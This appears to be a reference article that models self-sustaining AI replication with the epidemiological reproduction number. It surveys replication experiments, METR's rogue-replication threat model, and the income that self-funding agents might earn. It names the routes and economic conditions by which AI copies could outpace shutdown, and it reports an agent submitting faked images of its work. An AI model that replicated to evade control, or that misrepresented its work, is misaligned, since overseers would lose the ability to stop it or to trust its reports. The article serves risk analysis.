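# Self-sustaining AI replication and the reproduction number of one

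## What it means for AI copies to sustain themselves

AI replication is self-sustaining when running copies of an AI system start new ones, without human help, fast enough to replace those that stop. A copy may stop because its money runs out, a hosting company closes its account, or someone finds and deletes it. The population can grow if each copy starts more than one new copy on average before it stops, but shrinks and eventually vanishes if the average is below one. Epidemiologists apply the same threshold to the average number of people each patient infects, to distinguish outbreaks that can spread from those that will fade.

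Nobody has yet observed an AI population taking off in this way. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) presents its model of such a takeoff as a prediction. But several of the abilities a takeoff would require exist, and researchers have been testing them, mostly one at a time.

### What a running copy needs

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are fixed by training and stored in a file. To produce text, a computer has to load the weights into memory and calculate with them, which for capable models usually takes specialised chips. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, ran a model of 27 billion weights on a single data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and needed two such processors for a model of 122 billion. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*,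 puts the rent for one H200, a recent Nvidia chip of this kind, at $100 to $200 for two days. A copy that occupies one around the clock therefore costs $50 to $100 a day, whether or not it does anything useful.

A model on its own only turns text into more text. An AI agent is a model combined with a program that acts on that text. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes how this program, called scaffolding, runs the model in a loop. The scaffolding sends the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a list of the kinds of action it can take. The model writes its next action. The scaffolding carries out the action on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, then adds the result to the text and sends everything back for the next step.

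A copy means one running instance of an agent, with whatever it needs to act and to start further instances: weights, the software that runs them, scaffolding, instructions, hardware, electricity, a network connection and often money. The weights need not be on the same machine as the rest. An agent can call a model that a company hosts, so a stolen access key can be enough to run another instance. Crawley and Tanaka list this as one route to replication. They also count a controller and its subordinate agents as a single member of the population when they act as one system, so that delegating a task does not count as reproduction.

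### Copying files, starting copies, sustaining a population

The word "replication" covers three achievements that differ enormously in difficulty.

Copying the weight file is the easy part. Any program with access to the file can make an exact copy using few resources, and there is almost no obstacle with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. But a thousand weight files on idle disks still amount to a population of zero. Crawley and Tanaka count copying weights, acquiring computing power or restarting a system only if it results in an additional active system that can help to add more.

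Starting a working copy on another machine takes much more. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on tests of dangerous abilities, defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete and functional replica of itself on other machines without human supervision, including its weights, application code and runtime environment. The UK's AI Security Institute divides this task into parts that it can test separately. The agent must obtain resources, for instance by signing up for a cloud account or passing an identity check with a forged ID photograph. It must also obtain the weights, which may be encrypted, and then get everything running on the new computers.

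Air and colleagues counted a replication as successful once the model on the new machine answered requests, whether or not it could start another replication. Their agents also passed a separate, stricter test, in which each replica broke into the next machine in a row of three. The researchers had rented those machines, planted a weakness in each and arranged for every replica to find exactly one next target. The experiment shows that a copy of a copy can still replicate, but not how many successors a copy would produce among machines that nobody had prepared, or how long it would last there.

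A self-sustaining population has to do all of this and also obtain the resources for it, repeatedly, at least as fast as copies disappear. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) shows the difference clearly in a simulation, partly because the programs in it are not intelligent. Each is a simple file-sharing server that rents its own machine and holds a Bitcoin wallet. Every twelve hours it checks whether to extend its lease and whether it can afford to create a child server. It creates one only if it would have enough money left to keep itself running for a set period, 90 days by default. With a lump sum of 10,000 euros and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. With simulated income, it maintained between 40 and 80 servers over 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths.

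The servers could replicate equally well in both runs, but their income differed. Dogariu and Pouwelse assumed the income in each run, so the simulation cannot show whether real users would pay.

Shutting down servers is ineffective only against copies that replace themselves at least as fast as defenders and bills remove them. The fleet without income replicated successfully but still ran out of money, even though no defender acted against it. Some common statements about replication therefore go too far. For example, Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that measures such as shutting down servers become ineffective once an AI system achieves reliable autonomous replication, which does not follow from replication alone.

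### The reproduction number

Whether AI copies sustain themselves depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of further working copies that one copy produces before it stops running. If R is 0.8, ten copies start eight successors over their lifetimes, those eight start six or seven, and after ten generations about one is left. If R is 1.2, ten copies start twelve, those twelve start about fourteen, and after ten generations there are around sixty. A population is subcritical if R is below one and supercritical if R is above one. Because R is an average, some copies in either kind of population will start none and others several, so anyone watching only a handful might struggle to tell whether the population is subcritical or supercritical.

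Only working copies count. Hintze, who comes to the subject from evolutionary biology, measures fitness by the mean number of viable offspring, so an offspring that cannot itself reproduce adds nothing. In one of Hintze's experiments, a tiny language model wrote out the program for building its successor twenty times in each of three generations. It got the program exactly right 14, 15 and 14 times, and every other attempt contained an error that broke the program. Counting every attempt would have given twenty offspring per parent, about 40 per cent too many.

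The simplest version of Crawley and Tanaka's model, in which copies work independently, shows what R consists of. Time runs in intervals, each as long as one attempt to add copies. An attempt succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ copies on average, and a fraction μ of the existing copies disappears in each interval. The expected population grows if κq is greater than μ. A copy lasts 1/μ intervals on average, so over its life it brings about

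R = κq / μ

further copies, and the condition for growth is the same as R > 1.

Suppose each copy makes one attempt per interval, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success adds two copies. If a quarter of the copies disappear in every interval, R is 0.8. If only one in six disappears, R is 1.2. The agents are equally skilled in both cases but survive longer in the second. R therefore depends on both the model and its surroundings, including the prices, weaknesses and defenders it encounters.

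### Where the idea comes from

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. His 1949 lectures appeared after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He imagined an automaton floating among a practically unlimited supply of parts. One component builds whatever machine a coded description specifies, another copies the description, and a controller operates the two in turn. Given a description of all three components, the automaton builds a second automaton and supplies it with a copy of the description.

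Von Neumann considered reproduction itself trivial, since crystals do it, according to Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*. He was puzzled by how living things have had descendants more complex than themselves. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, which suggests that each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. He concluded that there is a critical size, which he guessed was millions of parts. Every automaton below that size makes something simpler than itself, while those above it can make others as complex as themselves or more so, and the process "can become explosive".

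Von Neumann's threshold is similar to R passing one, except that it concerns the complexity of the offspring instead of their number. Getting parts and energy is most of the problem for AI copies, but von Neumann assumed a supply of parts for his automata and postponed the question of fuel and energy to a later design.

The degeneration he described, however, is mostly not a problem for them, because a copied file is identical to the original. Hintze did find something similar when a model reproduces by training a new network on its own output. After about two days' work on an H200, the network trained by one small model had recovered only about a third of that model's lead over random guessing on a set of benchmarks. Copying the weights is therefore the realistic way for a capable model to reproduce. Hintze points out that exact copies cannot evolve, but a population can grow without evolving.

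The discussion of AI systems in particular owes its vocabulary to METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In 2023 Kinniment and colleagues at METR defined "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system is capable of it to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

- make money, for example by freelance work or cybercrime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
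- install its weights and scaffolding on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately did not require the system to be able to steal its own weights or otherwise escape from its developer, though many readers would expect this requirement. Somebody else might leak or steal the weights, and they wanted a threshold that would still help to bound the risk if that happened. The choice looks sensible now that there are capable open-weight models, which do not need to escape because their weights are already public.

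The definition lists abilities, though, but no rate of growth. A system could have all four abilities and still have an R of 0.5 if hosting companies closed its accounts quickly enough. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation* recalled that the concept began "primarily as a benchmark rather than a threat model". According to the commenter, it roughly tracked other dangers and was easier to measure, and people later forgot the distinction.

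METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. According to Air and colleagues' summary, it defines autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. In their own account of the sequence, an agent acquires new computing power and deploys copies there, and the copies repeat the process without human oversight. Defenders then have to disable every copy, because they can no longer contain the agent at a single point.

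Such a sequence starts with an event that sets a first copy running outside human control. This start could be a deliberate release by a person or an agent's own escape, and Air and colleagues consider both. All the copies that descend from one start form a chain.

Companies' safety policies have moved in the opposite direction from the research. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic first listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, then demoted it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it altogether in 2026. OpenAI reclassified autonomous replication as a research topic, so it no longer delays a model's release.

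Money became a central concern in April 2026, when *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) described an AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and allocating its own resources, without continuing human involvement. The paper sets out four levels leading to such a system. At the first, an ordinary agent depends on a sponsor who pays for everything. At the second, a self-funding agent covers its own costs but runs on a single host, so closing that host can disable it however much money it has. At the third, the agent copies itself across hosts, and at the fourth it also revises its own strategies and code as conditions change.

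Qu and colleagues distinguish reproduction from scaling. A company that runs a thousand instances of an agent on its own account has scaled it up, and can switch them all off by stopping payment. In reproduction, each new instance can itself earn, adapt and reproduce. The line persists if new instances appear faster than existing ones are shut down, which is the condition R > 1 expressed in terms of rates.

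The abilities that determine R mostly improve gradually. One generation of models finds slightly more paid work than the last, gets into a few more machines, or goes unnoticed a little longer. R could therefore rise from 0.9 to 1.1 without a breakthrough. At 0.9 every chain eventually dies out, whereas at 1.1 some chains could keep growing for as long as there is computing power to pay for or take. Does gradual progress in ability produce a sudden change in outcome when R passes one?

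## What changes when the reproduction number passes one

As R passes one, the chance that a single start leads to a lasting population begins to rise gradually from zero. At an R of 1.05, about 95 starts in 100 still die out under the simplest assumptions. R is only an average, and a chain with one or two copies running can end through bad luck even when R is above one. If copies run for ten days on average, a surviving population at this R takes more than four months to double.

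### The chance that a chain dies out

Mathematicians describe such a chain as a branching process. The first copy leaves a random number of successors: none with probability p₀, one with probability p₁, two with probability p₂, and so on. Each successor then leaves a random number of its own, with the same probabilities and regardless of how the other copies fare. The reproduction number is the average, R = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + …

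Let q be the probability that the chain eventually dies out. (In the formula from Crawley and Tanaka, q was the chance that an attempt to add copies succeeds. From here on it means extinction.) If the first copy leaves no successors, the chain is already over. If it leaves one, that successor's own chain has to die out, which happens with probability q. If it leaves two, both of their chains have to die out, which happens with probability q × q. Adding up the cases gives

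q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + …

The right-hand side is the generating function of the offspring numbers, G(q), so the equation is q = G(q).

The equation always has the solution q = 1, because the probabilities add up to one. In 1873, Francis Galton asked how likely a surname is to vanish if men have random numbers of sons. The clergyman Henry Watson found the right equation but took q = 1 as the answer and wrongly concluded that every surname must die out.

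We can find the correct solution by going one generation at a time, as *A primer on the use of probability generating functions* (Miller, 2018) does for infectious diseases. Let q₁ be the probability that the chain has ended by the first generation, which is p₀, or G(0). The chain has ended by the second generation if every successor's chain has ended within one generation, so q₂ = G(q₁). Likewise, q₃ = G(q₂), and so on. These probabilities can only rise, but they can never exceed a solution x of the equation. Because G is an increasing function, if q is below x, then G(q) is below G(x), which equals x. The probabilities therefore converge to the smallest solution between 0 and 1, which is the extinction probability.

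In Miller's simplest example, each individual causes either three new infections or none. If 30 per cent of AI copies leave three successors and the rest leave none, R is 0.9. The probability that the chain has ended is then 0.70 after one generation, 0.80 after two, 0.86 after three and 0.96 after ten, and it approaches 1. If 40 per cent of copies leave three successors, R is 1.2. The probability is then 0.60, 0.69, 0.73 and 0.76 after the first four generations, but it levels off at 0.82. The remaining 18 per cent of chains never die out, at least while computing power is available.

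The change happens at exactly R = 1 because R is the slope of G at q = 1. Plotted against q, G curves upwards and meets the diagonal at q = 1. If the slope there is one or less, the curve lies above the diagonal everywhere to the left, and there is no smaller solution. If the slope is greater than one, the curve is below the diagonal just to the left of q = 1, so it must cross the diagonal at a smaller q. According to *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes* (2012), J. F. Steffensen first proved the full result in the 1930s. Extinction is certain even when R is exactly one, unless every copy leaves exactly one successor.

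### Constant rates of copying and removal

Suppose each running copy starts new copies at a constant rate of b per day, and the removal rate is d per day. Then R = b/d. Whatever happens first to a lone copy, it is one of two things. Either the copy stops, with probability d/(b + d), or it starts another, with probability b/(b + d). In the second case there are two copies, and both of their chains have to die out:

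q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] q²

The two solutions are q = 1 and q = d/b, which equals 1/R. The probability of extinction is the smaller of the two, so it is 1 if R is at most 1 and 1/R if R is greater than 1. A lineage that starts from one copy therefore has probability 0 of surviving indefinitely if R is at most 1, and probability 1 − 1/R if R is greater than 1.

Qu and colleagues' condition for a line of agents to persist, b > d in these terms, only makes survival possible. A line that starts with one copy will probably still die out if b is only slightly greater than d. Similarly, *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* points out that an R above one is necessary but not sufficient for a new infection to establish itself.

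Below the threshold, every chain of copies ends, so the useful measure is its total size. The first copy produces R successors on average, those produce R² between them, and the expected total is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

| R | Mean number of copies in a chain | Chance that a start survives, constant rates | Chance that a start survives, Poisson offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
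| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.05 | no finite average | 5% | 9% |
| 1.5 | no finite average | 33% | 58% |
| 2 | no finite average | 50% | 80% |

(The last column makes a different assumption about how successors are spread among copies, which the next subsection explains.)

Even below one, raising R from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the average number of copies per start by ten, although the chance of lasting survival stays at zero. If each copy does some harm while it runs, the average total harm per start also grows tenfold. A typical chain is much smaller than the average, though. At R = 0.99, half of all chains consist of only the first copy, while about one in twenty runs to more than a hundred copies, and these few long chains account for most of the average.

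Just above one, on the other hand, most chains look much as they did just below it. *A hybrid stochastic-deterministic approach to explore multiple infection and evolution in HIV* gives a formula for the chance that an infection grows to K infected cells before it can die out:

(1 − 1/R) / (1 − (1/R)ᴷ)

Raising R from just below one to just above it changes the chance of reaching a large population much more than the chance of reaching a small one. A chain of AI copies has about an 8 per cent chance of reaching ten copies running at the same time if R is 0.95, and about 12 per cent if R is 1.05. The chance of reaching a hundred is about 0.03 per cent at R = 0.95 and 4.8 per cent at R = 1.05, roughly 150 times as high.

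### When a few copies do most of the copying

Two populations with the same R can have different chances of survival. The Poisson column in the table applies if every copy runs for the same length of time and starts new copies at random moments at a constant rate. Under constant removal, lifetimes also vary, so some copies stop within the hour while others last for weeks and leave many successors. This widens the spread in the number of successors per copy without changing the average, and at R = 1.05 it lowers the chance of survival from 9 per cent to 5 per cent.

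For an R slightly above one, there is a convenient approximation:

chance of survival ≈ 2(R − 1) / V

where V is the variance of the number of successors, a standard measure of how widely it is spread. V is about 1 for Poisson offspring and about 2 for constant rates, which accounts for most of the difference.

The spread could be far wider for AI copies. Most copies might find no usable machine, while one that comes across a company's cloud credentials could start hundreds. In the example with Crawley and Tanaka's formula where R was 1.2, one attempt in ten succeeded, each success added two copies, and one copy in six disappeared per interval. Suppose instead that one attempt in a hundred succeeds and each success adds twenty copies. The formula still gives an R of 1.2, because it uses only the product of the success rate and the number of copies added. But the chance that a line started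 by one copy survives falls from 13 per cent to just under 2 per cent, assuming that success and loss are independent within an interval.

In an extreme case, one copy in a hundred leaves 105 successors and the other 99 leave none. R is 1.05, but a chain started by one copy survives only about once in a thousand tries. The first copy is very likely to leave no successors, which ends the chain. If each productive copy left 200 successors, R would rise to 2, but the chance of survival would still be only 0.8 per cent. Raising R further in this way could never lift that chance above 1 per cent.

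Epidemiologists encountered the same problem with SARS in 2003, when some patients infected unusually many others. *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (2005) warns that an estimate of R for a whole population can hide this variation. A measured R for AI copies would have the same weakness. It would indicate whether a lasting population is possible, but estimating the odds that a single escape would lead to one would also require knowing how evenly the copies reproduce.

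When copies reproduce unevenly, fewer chains survive, but the survivors are larger. After g generations, the average number of running copies per start is Rᵍ, including chains that have already ended. Miller divides this average by the fraction of chains still going to get the average size of the survivors. At R = 1.05 with constant rates, the overall average after ten generations is 1.6 copies. About 89 per cent of chains have ended by then, and the survivors average 14 copies each.

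Surviving chains can be misleading below the threshold too. At R = 0.95, about 7 per cent of chains are still going after ten generations, and those average nearly nine copies. Anyone who noticed only these chains would see growth from one copy to nine and might well conclude that R was above one.

### Many starts

The odds for a single start matter less if there are many of them. If n copies begin independently, all n chains have to die out for the population to vanish. Under constant rates this has probability (1/R)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one chain survives is

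1 − (1/R)ⁿ

This is the usual estimate for the risk of a major epidemic from several initial cases, and it holds for a wide range of disease models, according to *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?*. At R = 1.05, one start has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a lasting population. Fifteen starts have a slightly better than even chance, and a hundred have a 99 per cent chance. At R = 0.95, a hundred starts produce about 2,000 copies in total before every chain ends. A million starts would produce more copies, but every chain would still end.

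The contrast between an R below one and an R above one is much sharper when replication starts many times. If a developer's model escapes once with an R slightly above one, its copies will probably die out by chance. But if thousands of people can download the weights and some of them deliberately set copies running, chance can't be relied on to end every line of copies.

The 99 per cent figure holds only if the starts are independent, and they may not be. A hundred copies of one model would tend to use the same tricks on the same hosting companies, so a single software patch or new identity check could end most of the chains at once. Uncertainty about R has a similar effect. If R is equally likely to be 0.95 or 1.05, and is the same for every start, a hundred starts have only about a 50 per cent chance of producing a lasting population, and ten thousand starts would hardly raise that chance.

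A steady stream of starts can also keep a population going when R is below one. Suppose there is one new start a day, R is 0.95 and copies run for ten days on average. Each start leads to 20 copies on average, so about 200 copies are running at any time. This population could persist for years without being self-sustaining, because it would die out if the starts stopped. A population with R above one that had already become large would keep growing without new starts.

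The same formula applies to copies already running, since each begins its own chain. Hartfield and Alizon (2013), in *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology*, found that an infection needs roughly 1/ln(R) cases, where ln is the natural logarithm, before it is likely to avoid dying out by chance. That is about 20 running copies at R = 1.05, but only one or two at R = 2. The rule gives only an order of magnitude. With 20 copies at R = 1.05, the chance of extinction is still 38 per cent, and it takes about 60 copies to reduce it to 5 per cent.

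Miller ran 500,000 simulated outbreaks for each combination of settings, in populations of 100 and 1,000 people. With an R of 2, almost every outbreak either died out while it was small or grew until it was running short of people to infect. Once a chain survives its vulnerable early period, chance has little further effect on whether it continues.

### Fate and speed

None of these probabilities depends on how fast copies reproduce, because R only compares one generation with the next. Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022) note in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* that R contains no information about time. If R is 2, cases roughly double with each generation, whether a generation lasts an hour or a year.

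For speed, the relevant quantity is the growth rate. With constant rates, N running copies start bN new ones per day while dN stop, so the population grows at a rate of b − d. The average lifetime of a copy is 1/d, and the growth rate can therefore be written as

growth rate = (R − 1) / average lifetime

In this model, the generation time equals the average lifetime. Parag and colleagues give the same expression for the early phase of a standard epidemic model. The doubling time is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by the growth rate.

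If copies last ten days on average, a population with an R of 1.05 grows by 0.5 per cent per day and doubles in about 139 days. At R = 1.5 it doubles in 14 days, and at R = 2 in 7 days. If resources did not run short, a chain that started from one copy and survived would take about six years to reach a million copies at R = 1.05, but a little over four months at R = 2. At R = 1.05, defenders would have years to find out how the copies spread and to bring R back below one.

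Growth may not start slowly, because copies could have much shorter lifetimes. If copies last one day instead of ten, a population with an R of 1.05 doubles in two weeks. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, R does not depend on how long each attempt to add copies takes, but the growth rate is inversely proportional to that time. In the example with an R of 1.2, the population doubles in about three weeks if each attempt takes a day, and in less than a day if each takes an hour. The odds of survival are the same in both cases. An AI model that works faster, with everything else in proportion, is therefore no more likely to establish a population, but there is much less time to respond if it does.

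The exact relation between R and the growth rate also depends on when in their lives copies reproduce. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, note that several equations exist for converting one into the other. If every copy waits exactly ten days before producing its successors, for example, the relation is R = e^(rT), where r is the growth rate and T the generation time. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* uses this equation for two mosquito-borne viruses. At R = 2, this equation gives a doubling time of 10 days, while the constant-rate model gives 7. At R = 1.05 they give 142 and 139 days, so the choice of equation makes little difference near the threshold.

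Populations just below the threshold shrink just as slowly. At R = 0.99 and an average lifetime of ten days, a population takes almost two years to halve. A thousand copies would become about 970 after a month, compared with about 1,030 at R = 1.01. The two populations would take many months to look clearly different, even though the one at R = 0.99 is certain to die out and the one at R = 1.01 is almost certain to survive.

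## Copies that pay for their own computing

A copy with money can rent a computer for its successor much as a person would. It needs a cryptocurrency wallet, companies that accept cryptocurrency, and a way to earn it. Qu and colleagues point out that the wallets and the companies already exist. Anyone who holds a wallet's secret keys controls the money in it, without a bank or proof of identity, and some companies sell cloud computing and access to language models for cryptocurrency. Earning money is harder. A copy has to cover its own running costs and earn extra to pay for further copies.

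### Breaking even and reproducing

Qu and colleagues give a separate condition for each. Their break-even condition is that an agent's expected income over some period, such as a week, at least equals its operating cost, which has five parts:

- inference, meaning the running of the model itself;
- external tools and paid services;
- rented servers and storage;
- fees on cryptocurrency transactions;
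- failures and retries.

Failed jobs may cost an agent a lot. If it gets paid for one in every ten jobs it attempts, about nine tenths of the money it spends on work goes to jobs that earn nothing.

Their persistence condition is the one described earlier: new copies must start faster than takedowns remove existing ones.

An agent can meet either condition without the other. One that earns exactly what it costs to run breaks even indefinitely but never has money left for a successor, so its R is zero. The file-sharing servers in Dogariu and Pouwelse's simulation reproduced without breaking even in the run where they had no income. All 33 births came in the first 25 days, and no server expired until day 49. The fleet easily met the persistence condition for those 25 days because it was spending the 10,000 euros it started with.

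A line that lasts has to meet both conditions, and money connects them, since only income beyond break-even can go on paying for new copies. Qu and colleagues do not combine the two. The following formula does, and is this reference's own simplification:

R = p(w − c)L / K

Suppose a copy earns w a day, costs c a day to run and lasts L days on average. Over its lifetime it has (w − c)L left after running costs. If each attempt to set up a new copy costs K and succeeds with probability p, the copy can pay for (w − c)L/K attempts, so its reproduction number is R = p(w − c)L/K. If w is less than c, the formula gives a negative number, and R is zero instead.

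The persistence condition still applies, because R is again the rate at which a copy starts new ones divided by the removal rate. Here the first rate is p(w − c)/K per day and the second is 1/L.

Suppose a copy costs $24 a day to run, which matches the figure of about one dollar an hour that Qu and colleagues quote for MiniMax M2.5, a cheap model. The other numbers are only illustrative: setting up a copy costs $100, four in five attempts work, and copies last 30 days on average.

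| Daily income | Left over each day | Attempts a copy can pay for | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24.00 | $0 | 0 | 0 |
| $25.00 | $1.00 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| $28.17 | $4.17 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| $36.00 | $12.00 | 3.6 | 2.88 |

At $25 a day the agent makes a profit, and an owner might be content to leave it running for years. But ten such copies would produce only two or three successors between them, and the line would soon die out. R reaches one at an income of

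w = c + K/(pL)

The gap between breaking even and reproducing is therefore K/(pL), or $4.17 a day in the example. It shrinks if set-up is cheaper and grows if copies are taken down sooner. If copies lasted only ten days, each would need to earn $12.50 a day more than it costs to run. If each copy occupied an H200 at the $50 to $100 a day mentioned earlier, with the other numbers unchanged, it would need to earn roughly $54 to $104 a day for R to reach one. R is very sensitive to the margin between income and running cost.

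### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that every dollar of surplus goes into new copies. But a copy that has to save $100 before each attempt might have $60 in its wallet when a hosting company shuts it down. If removal is equally likely on any day and the copy's savings are lost, an income of $28.17 gives an R of only about 0.65, and the threshold rises to about $29.67.

Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. In one, all copies share a wallet, so nothing is lost in this way. In another, each copy keeps its own money. In the third, each copy has its own wallet but passes part of its surplus to the developer. This reduces R by the same fraction, so a developer who took two thirds of the surplus would reduce an R of 2.88 to 0.96. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that benefit the developer to appear first, since developers have more reason to build them. If so, the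 developers of the first self-funding agents may well take the money that would otherwise have paid for copies.

Reserves also lower R, because a copy that saves for a bad month before it reproduces may not last long enough to reproduce. A copy that earns $36 a day needs two weeks to save one week's running costs, which lowers R from 2.88 to about 1.8. Dogariu and Pouwelse's servers keep 90 days' rent by default. The copy in the example would need six months to save that much, and since copies last one month on average, R would fall below 0.01.

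The servers could be this cautious because nobody was shutting them down, but the caution did not help them. Dogariu and Pouwelse let each server inherit a slightly altered caution setting from its parent. While income was flowing, the less cautious half produced 0.0294 children per day and the more cautious half 0.0198. When income stopped, the cautious servers died slightly more often, at 0.0088 deaths per day against 0.0066 for the less cautious. Dogariu and Pouwelse think the pauses in income were too short for reserves to matter.

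Debt could let a copy start successors before it has earned the money to pay for them. A hosting company that bills at the end of the month, for example, in effect lends the copy a month's rent.

Average income can give the wrong R when some copies earn more than others. Suppose copies earn $24 a day on average, exactly their running cost, but half of them earn $48 and half earn nothing. Putting the average into the formula gives an R of zero. But the copies that earn nothing stop once their starting money is gone (K has to include that money), while each of the others produces 5.76 successors on average, so R for the whole population is 2.88. If instead every copy's income varies from month to month, a copy without reserves can go bankrupt in a bad month that it could have survived with them, which shortens L.

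The simulated fleet with income had a similar imbalance. About 160 of its 270 servers lasted less than 80 days, and a few rich ones copied themselves often enough to replace them. R can therefore be one or higher even if the average agent loses money, depending on how much the best earners make.

### What agents could earn as freelancers

The best evidence on lawful work comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. It consists of 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. The projects were worth a little over $144,000 in total, or about $600 each on average. Human judges compare an agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

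When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of projects. Qu and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that agents struggle to earn a living, but it is now badly out of date. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports July 2026 results for two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Acceptable projects | Average fee per project attempted | Spending limit per project |
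|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 16.1% | $97 | $150 |

The fees are a rough calculation, the success rate multiplied by $600. They suggest that Opus 4.8 would just about break even if it spent its whole allowance on every project, while the other two would lose money. Fable 5 would make a profit if it spent less than $97 on average. In October 2025 the same calculation would have given the best agent $15 per project. (Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the projects because US export controls interrupted the test. If it had failed all the rest, its score would have been 14.6 per cent.)

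These fees are probably overestimates, because agents may well do better on small, cheap projects than on expensive ones. More importantly, the testers gave each agent its projects, with instructions and files. A copy on its own would have to find clients, win their trust and get them to pay. All three models also run on their developers' services, so a copy that used one would depend on an account that the developer could close.

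Part of the improvement came from spending more. The agents in the July round worked with a second agent, which inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction until it passed or the money ran out. These checks raise both income and cost, so a higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean a higher margin.

Agents also can't reliably tell when their work is good enough. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with AI, the AI judges overrated GPT-5.5's results nearly threefold and Opus 4.8's by about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the model. A client who discovered this would presumably refuse to pay and might report the account.

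Newer models also struggle to finish a job to a professional standard. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave models some of its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65 per cent on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. A client who pays only for acceptable work may pay nothing for a job that is two thirds done, so an agent could improve a great deal on such tests before its income rose much, and its income could then rise quickly.

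### What agents have earned in practice

There are few results from agents that run small businesses. In one experiment, five agents each received £20 and a year to make the highest profit. A human handled the banking for one of them, which posts as Wren Collective. That agent reported a balance of £19.97 and no sales of its only product, a manual, though it had only just begun to advertise.

The programmer Simon Willison recounts on his weblog that the company Andon Labs had AI open a shop in San Francisco and then a café in Stockholm. A café has to pay for premises and food as well as computing, so even a profit would be weak evidence of whether an agent could support itself online.

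The most favourable ordinary figure comes from a 2025 LinkedIn post, cited by Qu and colleagues, describing an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within one week. That is $28.57 a day, which would give an R of 1.1 in the example above. But this is one person's account of one week, and a second agent might not earn as much from another 2,000 posts.

A few agents have earned far more from cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account and a wallet, which a BBC headline described as a crypto millionaire. A million dollars would pay for 10,000 set-ups at $100 each. However, Qu and colleagues note that most such agents have a single source of income, usually issuing joke currencies known as meme coins, and that a change in one platform's rules could end it. An average would hide an exceptional earner like Truth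 Terminal, but its fortune depended on public attention, which thousands of copies could not all attract.

### The iLands agents

In August and September 2026, journalists and academics began to receive emails from AI agents looking for work. The agents came from iLands, a platform where people create agents that act on their own. Each agent has a balance of credits, which the company calls tokens. It uses them up as it thinks, writes or makes pictures, and can earn more by working.

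The founder, Kaixin Tang, gave the prices in a statement posted by Smith (2026), a freelance writer. A thousand credits correspond to about a dollar of computing, and a new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 credits. More than 27,000 agents were spending an average of 230 credits a day, or about 23 cents. At that rate, the starting credits would last two to six weeks. An agent that runs out enters a suspended state called "Deep Rest" and can be revived with new credits.

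A single payment of $20 would have covered an average agent's costs for almost three months, yet many seem to have struggled to earn even that. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that one agent, Yun, wrote to the website Futurism that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 from outside the platform and that its service had received no orders in 26 days. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes how Smith received more than a dozen offers in three days, most of them to do research for about $25.

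The agents often offered services that nobody needed. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, lists one that offered to describe what is visible on street-view maps and another that offered to explain, for a fee, what an AI agent is. One email offered a story titled "AI agents are selling; almost nobody's buying".

Some agents did find customers. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*, Bronsdon (2026) describes buying an article from an agent called Sarah Kelly. The article puts the agent's running costs at between a few hundred and a few thousand credits a day, so the $8 would have lasted between a few days and a few weeks. According to the article, the agent had previously relied on gifts and work within the platform, and this was its first money from outside.

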